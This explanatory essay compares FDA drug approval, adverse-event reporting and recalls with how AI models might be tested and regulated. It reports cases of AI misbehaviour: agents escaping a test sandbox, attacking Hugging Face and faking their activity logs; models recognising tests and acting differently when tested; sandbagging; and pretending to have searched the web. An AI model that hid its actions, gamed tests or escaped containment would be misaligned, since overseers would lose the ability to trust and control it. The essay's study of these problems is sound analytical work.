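If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. Many drugs go on sale with less evidence than that. The FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) recommends data on 1,500 people for drugs used long-term to treat non-life-threatening conditions, and only 100 of them need to have taken the drug for a year. A harm that appears only after a year could affect up to 3% of patients and go undetected.

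*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that the rule also applies to subgroups. A trial with no pregnant women gives no upper limit for the risk in pregnancy, which is one reason ordinary trials might have missed the danger of thalidomide.

Suppose a developer runs a model through 10,000 tests without a failure. The true failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300 failures a day if people use the model a million times a day. The rate could also be zero, and the developer cannot tell from these tests which is true.

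Running a test on an AI model costs far less than enrolling a patient in a trial, so AI developers can more easily use large samples. Lowering the limit from 300 failures a day to one would take 3 million runs without a failure, which is feasible for many kinds of test. The harder problem is that the rule depends on assumptions that are roughly true of most drugs but often false of AI models.

The rule of three assumes that the tester would notice a single failure. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI researchers searched about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that their automated search would reliably find a new kind only if it occurred at least ten times. Finding none therefore ruled out rates above roughly 1 in 35,000, whereas the rule of three would have given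 a limit of 1 in 233,000.

### Whether tests resemble use

The results of a drug trial apply best to patients like those who took part, so the FDA wants companies to enrol the kinds of people who will use the drug. AI tests rarely sample ordinary use. Testers write most of the prompts themselves or choose ones that have caused trouble before. Such tests are good at finding failures but give little idea of how often those failures will happen in ordinary use.

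Williams and colleagues tried to fix this by simulating a release. They took real ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used the failure rate in these replies to forecast the rate after release. For behaviours that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, the method correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

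The simulation was less accurate at forecasting exact rates. The results for GPT-5.4 did not support the main preregistered hypothesis, which was that the simulation would forecast rates more accurately than assuming each would stay the same as for the previous model. The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated setting and the real one.

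Agents are harder to test realistically because what they do depends on files, websites and other systems. Connecting an unreleased agent to the real systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, as happened in the break-ins of summer 2026. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate these systems using past records and a copy of the relevant code. A third model then tried to tell the simulated sessions from real ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the records and code, the rate was 11.6%.

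### Updates, attackers and shared flaws

A tablet sold next year should contain the same compound as the tablets in the trial, but AI companies change their models, the models' standing instructions and the software around them. Williams and colleagues found that typical behaviour varied more while a single model was on the market than between successive models, though changes to the instructions may explain part of this. A test result may therefore stop applying to a product whose name has not changed.

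Some users also deliberately try to make an AI model fail, whereas patients don't look for the circumstances in which a drug will hurt them. The rule of three bounds the failure rate only for inputs like those in the test, and an attacker chooses different ones. A prompt that would turn up by chance once in a billion conversations can become common once somebody posts it online. Amazon's researchers bypassed Claude Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release.

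Test runs of an AI model are also less likely to be independent than patients' reactions in a drug trial. One patient's bad reaction does not usually make the next patient's more likely, and people's bodies differ. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a prompt that makes one copy fail will probably make the others fail too. The 10,000 clean runs might consist of 100 prompts, each repeated 100 times. If failure depends entirely on the prompt, the developer has then run only 100 independent tests, and the limit rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 100.

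Shared flaws can also cause many failures at once. An average of 300 failures a day could mean several weeks with few failures, then thousands in one afternoon. Communication between agents makes this worse, as OpenAI found when about 700 agents joined the same attack.

### Models that recognise tests

Investigators do not tell patients or doctors who is getting a drug, because people behave differently when they know. Unlike a drug, an AI model may itself recognise that it is being tested, and may then behave differently from how it would in normal use. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness".

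Researchers usually measure whether a model can tell a test from real use by showing it a transcript and asking which one it came from. They score the answers by AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues tested nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of AI agents performing tasks.

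*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) summarises those results and repeats the exercise with 12 models and 746 newer transcripts. Scores ran from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model tested from each company scored highest among that company's models. Stronger models have come out since, and they would probably score higher.

In a starker result from Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 classed 98.9–100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. It seems to have relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Some of its mistakes about real conversations were understandable, because the users were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

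A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about being tested otherwise, so researchers also read models' written reasoning for remarks about it. But a lack of such remarks is weak evidence that a model hasn't noticed the test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Britain's AI Security Institute for two successive Anthropic models. Asked after a test, Claude Opus 4.5 identified it as one 12.5% of the time, and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Yet unprompted remarks about being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so a developer looking only at those remarks would have thought test awareness was declining.

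Evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is more mixed. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes when its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, because an obviously dangerous task could prompt both suspicion and caution. In one episode, the model's reasoning included the observation that it was probably in a simulated test and a guess that the testers wanted it to pour a liquid, and the model then poured it. Overall, *SayDo* reports no systematic effect on outcomes.

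Artificial tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites a study of Google's Gemini agents in which more realistic settings, with fewer nudges to misbehave, cut measured sabotage to almost zero. The models in Anthropic's 2026 incidents did their damage while treating real companies' systems as part of a simulation. Because a model that treats its setting as simulated may behave either more recklessly or better than it otherwise would, a regulator cannot correct every score in the same direction.

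According to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 from tests that gave it an incentive to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame somebody for a crime. The model's output had often mentioned that it was being tested, so the company did not trust the results to show how it would behave in a real emergency.

More realistic test settings will only partly keep AI models from suspecting a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes clues in an unrealistic setting from clues in the task itself. If nobody yet trusts AI models with a certain high-stakes job, a model given that job has good reason to suspect a test, however convincing the details are.

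### "Cannot" and "will not"

A developer can claim that a model is safe because it *cannot* do something dangerous or because it *will not*. The two claims involve different endpoints and need different evidence.

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do. Testers give the model good tools, many attempts and strong encouragement to succeed. If it still cannot break into a well-defended network, an ordinary user probably cannot make it do so either. The FDA considers data on drug doses above the ones a company plans to sell highly informative about safety. Capability evaluations are similar in that they need not resemble normal use.

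However, although one success proves that the model has the ability, even a hundred failures may only mean that the testers asked badly. Li and colleagues found a modest example in earlier research, which had used the same few questions to measure every model's ability to recognize when it was being tested. Choosing the best questions for each model raised some scores by up to 0.08, so the standard questions had missed part of the ability. A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. New software can also give an old model abilities that it lacked when it was tested.

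Even a perfect capability evaluation supports releasing a model only if it shows that the model cannot do something dangerous, and models can now hack. In its report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes their overall hacking abilities as the strongest of any models it has released. The case for releasing such a model has to rest on safeguards that block misuse and on evidence that the model will not attack anyone on its own initiative.

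A claim that a model "will not" do something covers every situation the model will meet, so it depends on every assumption behind the rule of three. Evaluation awareness also weakens this claim the most. The same report raises Anthropic's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing the incidents in its hacking tests.

The FDA's proposed competency tests for medical AI would do little to show that a general-purpose model will never do something terrible, because they measure whether a device can do a defined job well.

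### Safety cases and interpretability

One response is to rely on a safety case instead of any single test. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, with evidence for each step. Engineers use them for nuclear plants and railways, and Gary Marcus suggested them for AI in his 2023 Senate testimony. For Tern, the imaginary model from *Certified Safe*'s approval process, the main claim might be that the chatbot will not help strangers break into computers. To support this, the developer could argue that Tern fails most hacking tasks even with expert help, that filters catch requests for the tasks it can do, and that staff would notice and stop an attack that got through. A regulator can then challenge the weakest of these claims.

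A safety case improves on a table of scores because it requires the developer to state its assumptions. Li and colleagues argue that a safety case built on an easily recognised test must allow for the possibility that the model behaved differently because it recognised the test. They recommend publishing awareness scores alongside safety results. But a safety case still depends on its evidence, and a well-written one could persuade officials who lack the expertise to see where that evidence falls short.

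Interpretability research might supply evidence that does not depend on a model's outward behaviour. It examines the numerical activity inside a model for signs of what the model has recognised or is about to do. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple detectors trained on this activity could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7.

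That shows the information is present, but not that the model has recognised a particular conversation as a test. Donnelly and colleagues checked whether interpretability methods can detect this recognition. They trained a version of the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. The symbol gave them a known answer to check the methods against. They then applied three families of methods, including ten simple detectors of the kind just described, to the model's activity from before the symbol appeared. None of the methods could reliably predict the symbol.

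The researchers consider this an easy case because their model responded mostly to conspicuous clues. Interpretability can still provide useful warnings. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that when Claude Mythos 5 took reckless actions for a user, its internal activity indicated awareness that the actions crossed a line. But finding a warning sign is much easier than certifying that there are none, and approval would require something closer to certification.

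### Staged release and rare harms

A developer could also release a model in stages, first to a few hundred organisations and then to everybody, much as drug trials expose more people in each phase. Early customers bring real tasks, so the evidence no longer depends on simulated ones, which a model may recognise as artificial. The White House order of June 2026 allows for an early release of this kind to trusted partners.

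Staged release works best against common failures. A harm that occurs once in a million conversations will probably not appear in the first 10,000. Carefully chosen partners also have little reason to attack the model, so their experience is weak evidence of what criminals will manage to do with it.

Defenders of an FDA for AI can fairly answer that drug trials miss rare harms too. The FDA accepts that no set of trials can be large enough to reveal every danger, because some risks emerge only when thousands or millions of people take a drug. It tolerates more uncertainty when a disease is deadly and patients have no good alternative. If approval is worthwhile for drugs despite this uncertainty, imperfect tests alone are not a reason to reject it for AI.

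The reply is convincing for failures whose damage is limited, such as bad advice about a rash. A drug that seriously injures one patient in 10,000 may still do far more good than harm, and doctors can stop prescribing it once the pattern is clear. The reply is less convincing when a single failure could be a catastrophe, because the catastrophe may happen before any pattern appears. Williams and colleagues concede that their simulations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including such a failure. At a million conversations a day, the released model would produce one about every ten days.

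## Adverse event reports and recalls for drugs and for AI

Drug trials miss rare harms, so the FDA also relies on post-market monitoring, or watching for harm after a product goes on sale. Monitoring detects some kinds of harm much more easily than others, and it protects people only if someone can still withdraw the product.

### How the FDA hears about harm

Doctors and patients can report a suspected side effect to the FDA or to the drug's maker. Reporting is mostly voluntary for them but compulsory for the company. The federal rule *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* (eCFR) requires a company with an approved drug to review everything it learns about possible harm, including from medical journals and sales abroad. The company has 15 days to report any event that is both serious and unexpected. Serious events include deaths, hospital stays, lasting disabilities and birth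 defects. An event is unexpected if the drug's label does not list it, or lists only a milder or vaguer version. The company sends its other reports every quarter for three years after approval, then once a year. If it fails to report, the FDA can withdraw the drug's approval.

The rule's definition of an adverse event includes overdoses, abuse, withdrawal symptoms and a drug's failure to work. A company can file a report without admitting that its drug caused the harm, so it has less reason to dispute the cause before filing.

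Each report describes one patient, identified by a code. The rule lists 34 items of information, including the patient's age and weight, the dose, the dates of treatment, other medicines and the lot number of the package. Two items help establish whether the drug caused the problem: whether it eased when the patient stopped taking the drug, and whether it came back when the patient started again. A rash that did both is much better evidence against the drug than one that only appeared after the patient took it.

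### Finding a signal

Regulators look through these reports for a signal, an event that people report with one drug more often than they would expect. A simple measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which sorts every report in a database into four groups:

| | Reports of the event | Reports of other events |
|---|---|---|
| The drug in question | *a* | *b* |
| All other drugs | *c* | *d* |

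PRR = [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] / [*c*/(*c* + *d*)]

The numerator is the share of the drug's reports that mention the event, and the denominator is the same share for all other drugs. Suppose a database holds 500 reports about a new painkiller, and 20 of them mention liver failure. It also holds 100,000 reports about other drugs, of which 1,000 mention liver failure. Then *a* is 20, *b* is 480, *c* is 1,000 and *d* is 99,000. The ratio is 4% divided by 1%, or 4.

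A common rule of thumb is to look more closely at a ratio of at least 2 if it is based on three or more reports and is statistically significant. The FDA uses a more elaborate method that gives less weight to ratios based on very few reports.

The PRR does not show how common the harm is, because the reports do not include how many people took the drug or how many cases went unreported. The PRR would be 4 whether 10,000 or 10 million people took the painkiller. With 10,000 users, the 20 reports would mean liver failure in at least one user in 500. With 10 million, they might mean one in 500,000, and perhaps no more than would have happened anyway.

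A high ratio does not show that the drug was the cause. Doctors might prescribe the painkiller mostly to people who already have liver disease, for example. Publicity can also distort the ratio. If a news story about rashes prompted another 1,500 reports of rashes from the painkiller, its total would rise to 2,000 reports and the PRR for liver failure would fall to 1, even though the drug's risk to the liver was the same. A signal is therefore a reason to do a study, using medical records or a new trial.

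### Two visible disasters and one hidden one

Doctors found the causes of the elixir and thalidomide disasters before the FDA had this system. In each case, the harm was unusual and people could connect it with one product.

Elixir Sulfanilamide stopped patients' kidneys within days. The bottle was labeled with the drug's name and maker, and patients had often taken it for nothing worse than a sore throat. A single doctor could see the pattern, as shown by a letter Ballentine reprints from A. S. Calhoun, a physician who had used sulfanilamide for years and then lost six patients to the new liquid form.

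Thalidomide was harder to identify because months passed between a mother taking the pill and giving birth, and it had been on sale in West Germany for about four years when Widukind Lenz raised the alarm. But severe limb defects of this kind were so rare that even a few in one city stood out. The timing also helped, because researchers traced the damage to a short period early in pregnancy, about 20 to 36 days after conception, and a mother's prescription could show whether she had taken the drug then. Tantibanchachai notes that thalidomide also damaged babies' ears, hearts and other organs. If it had caused only heart defects, which are much more common at birth, Lenz might not have noticed them.

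Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck began selling in 1999, made heart attacks more likely. Many users were older patients with arthritis, some of whom would have had heart attacks anyway, so doctors had little reason to suspect the drug or to report a heart attack as a possible side effect.

The first strong evidence against Vioxx came from VIGOR, a trial published in 2000 that compared it with an older painkiller, naproxen, in about 8,000 patients. Those on Vioxx had several times as many heart attacks. The trial had no placebo group, however, and Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. In 2004, a trial testing whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel settled the question. Of nearly 2,600 patients, 46 on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on a placebo. Merck withdrew the drug that September, after about 20 million Americans had taken it. David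 Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues later estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

In the 2004 trial, the rate of these events was 1.5 per 100 patients a year on Vioxx and 0.78 on the placebo. A doctor with 100 patients would therefore have expected about six such events in four years if they all took Vioxx and three if none did. The trial's patients were fairly healthy, so a real practice might have seen more in both cases. No doctor could have told the difference from chance. Vioxx probably harmed far more Americans than the elixir and thalidomide together, but it took a randomised trial to establish the harm.

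### Which AI harms people would notice

Some harms from AI are discrete and traceable, as the elixir's were. An AI agent's break-in leaves records, has an identifiable victim and happens at a particular time. Hugging Face noticed the attack by OpenAI's agents and shut it down itself, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face could see more than 17,000 automated actions, but OpenAI took days to connect them with its own test. Network intruders do not usually identify themselves, so an attack can be harder to trace to a company than the elixir, which had Massengill's name on the bottle.

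The records can also be incomplete or false. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs. It also cites a Reuters report that linked the company to an earlier, undisclosed incident in May, when agents hijacked a German website. Even traceable incidents can go uncounted if the developer does not look for them or does not report what it finds.

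Other AI harms resemble those of Vioxx because they add to problems that were already common. Fraud, distress and loneliness all existed before chatbots. If a model makes convincing scam messages easier to write, more people will lose money, but a victim cannot tell which model wrote the message, or whether any did. A proportional reporting ratio (PRR) would be little help, since victims usually could not name a product in their reports.

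A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can count every conversation, which gives it an advantage over drug makers, since drug regulators lack a comparable count of total use. But the company usually cannot see what happened to the user afterwards, whereas a doctor can observe what happens to a patient who takes a drug.

A company could get closer to an answer by randomly assigning users to one of two versions of a model and following them up. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in some harm from 1% to 1.2% of users, it would need about 43,000 people in each group. That would be huge for a drug trial, but it is a small fraction of a popular chatbot's users. This method might work for distress but not for fraud, because the person harmed by fraud is not the person using the model.

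A third possibility is a harm that happens once and cannot be undone, such as a model helping somebody release a dangerous virus. In this case, *a* in the formula stays at zero until it is too late to prevent the harm. Monitoring can still help if it covers near misses, and the break-ins of 2026 may turn out to be examples. But nobody knows how many escapes from a test environment would normally precede a catastrophe, or whether the catastrophe would resemble them.

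### Reporting laws for AI

California was the first American state to require developers to report AI incidents. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

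1. somebody gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a death or injury results;
2. a "catastrophic risk" comes about and does harm;
3. a developer loses control of a model, and a death or injury results;
4. a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

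Only the fourth kind of incident can be reportable before anyone is hurt. It excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", so a developer does not have to report lies a model tells while being tested for deception.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same four definitions but sets a shorter deadline. The governor signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

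| Law | Normal deadline | Urgent deadline | First annual summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovering the incident | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Due 1 January 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred | 24 hours, on the same condition | Due from 1 January 2028 |
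| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | No separate deadline | None required of the kind the two states will publish |

The FDA's deadline for reporting serious and unexpected adverse events is also fifteen days. It suits drugs better than AI agents, because patients take a drug one dose at a time, while the attack on Hugging Face took only hours.

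The penalties are small for companies of this size. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts California's maximum at $1 million per violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of what the state originally planned.

### Why California did not require a report of the OpenAI attack

Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, testified at a state legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

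The fourth definition is less clear-cut. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exception covers only tests designed to elicit deception against the developer. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so if the agents faked their logs to avoid detection, the state could argue that the exception doesn't apply. It would still have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Snow testified before METR published its findings in late August, so he may not have known about the logs.

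Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. It would also have required yearly outside audits and a means of shutting models down, neither of which is in SB 53.

California's reports are less useful for spotting patterns than the FDA's. The law requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. It does not specifically require the model's version or the number of people using it. The reports are also confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, whereas the FDA publishes drug reports without patients' names, so anyone can calculate a PRR from them.

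No official count is available yet. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the state's first summary as due on 1 January 2027. The summary will contain only anonymised totals. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. A total of zero would not settle that question, since it could mean that nothing reportable had happened or that reportable events had not been reported.

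Regulators can check a report only if they can examine the evidence themselves. In 1937 a Georgia druggist told an FDA inspector that he had sold six ounces of the elixir to one patient, who was well. Another inspector found 12 ounces missing from the returned gallon, and further questioning revealed two deaths. METR had less freedom to investigate at OpenAI. According to Mission Local, the company limited the inquiry to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular behaviour in May. METR also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

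California may widen its law. On 18 November Governor Newsom's office recommended more incident reporting, mandatory outside testing and state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The legislature would have to act on these proposals. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, also concludes that the state must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. It describes the law as a first step that can supply evidence for later ones, and notes that Illinois has adopted a similar framework.

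### Reporting in the European Union

European law has a wider definition. As DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, a "serious incident" is a malfunction or other incident that "directly or indirectly" leads to an outcome such as a single death; serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. One death from a chatbot's bad medical advice could qualify, even without 50 victims or a loss of control.

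The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign as one way to show they comply, adds deadlines. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Under the code, they have ten days to report a death and 15 to report most other serious harm.

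The attack on Hugging Face would fit the cybersecurity category fairly well. Whether OpenAI had to report it depends partly on the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. Drug law requires companies to report during testing too. If a company suspects that its drug caused an unexpected and life-threatening reaction in a trial, it must tell the FDA within seven days, which is less time than it has for a similar event after approval.

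The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* (Future of Life Institute) also requires signatories to keep track of relevant information in advance, because information about an incident is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time a company learns of the incident. This is a sensible rule for AI agents, whose logs may be the only record of what happened. Like the FDA's rule, the code does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

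A separate part of the Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring, to report serious incidents to national authorities. But the EU has postponed its main rules for many of these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The reporting duty may have little practical effect before then. In November 2025, the European Commission published a form for reporting incidents with general-purpose models, but it does not appear to have published a count of the reports it has received.

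### Withdrawing a drug and withdrawing a model

The FDA generally cannot order a company to recall an ordinary prescription drug, even when it knows the drug is dangerous. It can withdraw approval and go to court to seize stock, but companies usually agree to a recall before the FDA does either. Lot numbers let companies recall one contaminated batch and leave the rest on sale.

A model that runs only on its developer's servers is far easier to withdraw than a medicine. In 1937 the FDA needed almost its entire field force to collect Elixir Sulfanilamide, while Anthropic could switch off Claude Fable 5 for every user as soon as it received the government's letter. The developer can also repair the model and restore access, as Anthropic did with a new classifier, whereas a drug maker cannot alter tablets that are already in people's homes.

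Switching off a model does not undo what it has already done. The harmful software that Claude Mythos 5 published during a test would have stayed on the systems that installed it even if the model had been shut down. Withdrawing a model from the public also may not stop the developer's own staff, or someone who has stolen a copy, from using it. A sudden shutdown may also hurt people who rely on the model, and officials will be more reluctant to order one as more hospitals and businesses come to rely on it.

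By contrast, nobody can collect every copy of a model once its weights are published. A bottle of elixir held a fixed number of doses, so inspectors who recovered nearly 98% of the supply prevented most of the deaths it could have caused. Even if a government deleted 98% of the copies of an open-weight model, anyone with a remaining copy could make more at almost no cost. The government could ask websites to remove the files or make it illegal to use them, which would probably deter businesses and casual users but not a determined criminal. Wiener told Mission Local that "countless" open models are already free to download, many of them developed overseas, where an American order might have no effect.

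Monitoring is also weaker for these models. People can run them on their own computers, so the developer has no logs or count of users and may first hear of a harm from the news. Even a prompt and accurate report would come too late for the developer to retrieve the model. The report could still be used to warn possible victims to strengthen their defences, and to help a regulator decide what to look for in the next model before its weights are published.

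## What approval costs and what it prevents

The harder a harmful product is to withdraw, the more reason a government has to examine it before release. But examination also has drawbacks, and economists and officials have argued since the 1970s over how serious they are for drugs.

A regulator can err by approving a harmful product or by refusing or delaying a good one. If the tests stay the same, a stricter standard means fewer wrongful approvals but more wrongful refusals.

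Regulators usually get more blame for wrongful approvals than for failing to approve useful drugs. When an approved drug injures people, their families can testify and critics can point to the decision responsible. A patient who dies waiting for a useful drug may never have heard of it. In *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, a 1977 essay on drug regulation, Seidman argued that Congress favours visible victims over unknown ones. He compared this with mining, where people will spend almost any amount to rescue a trapped miner but comparatively little per life saved on making mines safer. Alexander Schmidt, then head of the FDA, told senators in 1974 that hearings criticising approvals had been too frequent to count, but that the agency could not find one in its history about its failure to approve a drug.

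The FDA can instead face pressure to act quickly when patients know what they are waiting for. AIDS and cancer groups have lobbied for faster decisions, and according to the book review in Reason, drugs that interest Congress or the national newspapers tend to get through review faster.

### When a gate is worth having

An approval requirement, or gate, is worth having when it prevents more harm than it costs in lost benefits. In a simple model, that means:

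p·s·H > (1 − p)·(f·B + D)

- p is the chance that a product is harmful.
- s is the share of harmful products that the review catches.
- H is the harm that one of them would do.
- f is the share of good products that the review refuses.
- B is the benefit of a good product.
- D is the cost of delaying a good product.

The left side is the average harm prevented per product reviewed, and the right side is the average benefit lost. Suppose that 2% of products are harmful, each would do 1,000 units of harm, and the review catches half of them. The review then prevents 0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 10 units of harm. If it also refuses a tenth of good products, each worth 50 units, and delay loses 5 units per good product, the benefit lost is 0.98 × (0.1 × 50 + 5) = 9.8 units, so the review is only just worth having. If it catches only a quarter of harmful products, it prevents 5 units of harm and still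 loses 9.8 units of benefit.

In the model, the set of products is fixed, but approval also changes what companies make and how they test it. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that firms facing a strict regulator have reason to run more tests than they otherwise would. They consider this testing, rather than the agency's decision, the main burden of approval. A company may therefore drop a bad product before applying, which is a benefit of approval. It may also abandon a good product because the tests would cost too much, and the formula leaves out that loss.

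### Peltzman's study of the 1962 law

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure what Americans had lost in this way. He counted new chemical entities, which are drugs based on a chemical that nobody had sold as a medicine before. About 42 a year reached the American market from 1951 to 1962, and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

To test whether the law caused the fall in new drugs after 1962, Peltzman modelled how the number of new drugs had responded to growth in demand for medicines and projected how many would have appeared without the law. The actual number was 61% below his projection, according to Hooper and Henderson's article for the Cato Institute.

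Peltzman also estimated what the effectiveness rule was worth to patients. If companies had been selling useless drugs on exaggerated claims, he reasoned, demand for a new drug should have started high and then dropped as doctors learned that it didn't work. He used prices and market shares to compare demand soon after launch with demand four years later. He found little difference, even for drugs launched before 1962, and concluded that there had been little waste for the law to prevent.

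Peltzman estimated, as Seidman reports, that the law saved about $100 million a year in spending on ineffective drugs. But it cost $300–400 million a year through fewer new drugs and less information about them, and about $50 million a year through weaker competition. Peltzman was much less certain about safety. He thought the law had not yet prevented much harm or held back any extraordinary advance, but he suspected that Americans would be better off accepting more risk in return for faster access.

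### The criticisms

The FDA attacked Peltzman's study at Senate hearings in 1973. Officials said that new drugs had begun to decline before 1962, which Peltzman had already tried to allow for. They also said that the number of truly important new drugs had been steady for 22 years. Peltzman replied that the FDA's idea of importance was highly subjective, and that an unpublished version of the agency's list showed a significant change.

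Sales figures support him on this point. Danzon and Keuffel (2014), in *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry*, describe a 1978 study by Henry Grabowski and two colleagues. The number of new chemical entities fell from 233 in 1957–61 to 76 in 1967–71, a drop of 67%. Their share of prescription drug sales fell from 20% to 5.5%, a drop of almost 73%. If the law had removed only minor drugs, the share of sales should have fallen by a smaller percentage than the number of new drugs.

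A better criticism is that Peltzman blamed the law for the whole shortfall. Grabowski's group compared the United States with Britain, which did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per research dollar fell sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. Something besides the American law was therefore making new drugs harder to find. The group concluded that the law had multiplied the cost of each new American drug by 2.3, a large effect but well short of the whole decline. Danzon and Keuffel think even this estimate may be too low, since British companies also wanted to sell in America and its rules may have discouraged their research too.

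Peltzman's estimate of the benefits is weaker still. His test works only if doctors can tell within four years whether a drug is effective. But Seidman observes that doctors generally learn little from experience without large controlled trials, so steady demand for a drug could mean either that it worked or that nobody had yet discovered that it didn't.

### The review of older drugs

Congress had also told the FDA to check whether the drugs it had cleared for safety alone since 1938 were effective. According to the FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* page, the agency hired the National Academy of Sciences and its research council to evaluate more than 3,400 of them. FDA staff then reviewed the findings and published their own. If a drug lacked substantial evidence for any of the uses on its label, the FDA moved to withdraw approval, and the company could ask for a hearing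 first. Copies of the drug and closely related drugs also had to come off the market.

The FDA's *A Brief History of the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research* reports that by 1984 the agency had found 2,225 products effective and 1,051 not effective, with 167 still pending. Almost a third of the products it had ruled on had failed.

This seems to conflict with Peltzman's view that doctors had wasted little money. Both could be right if the failed products sold poorly, since the review counted products while Peltzman counted dollars. A useful product could also have failed because it lacked good evidence.

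The review also affects how to read the figure of 61%. If a third of the drugs in Peltzman's projection would have been ineffective, and the law kept out all of those, then 67 of every 100 projected drugs would have been good, and 39 appeared. Americans would have lost 28 of the 67 good drugs, or about 42%, whereas Hooper and Henderson suggest that Americans may have about 60% fewer *good* new drugs because of the law. This calculation is rough. The FDA's review covered combinations of older ingredients as well as new chemicals, and the calculation still assumes that the law caused the whole shortfall.

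Removing the failed drugs took decades. Lachman Consultants' *After 50 Years, FDA Finalizes DESI Notice* (2026) reports that the FDA closed one of the last cases only in May 2026, when it decided that two hormone tablets for menopausal symptoms lacked substantial evidence. FDA policy lets a drug stay on sale while its case is open. If Congress required approval for AI models, it would likewise have to decide what to do about those already in use.

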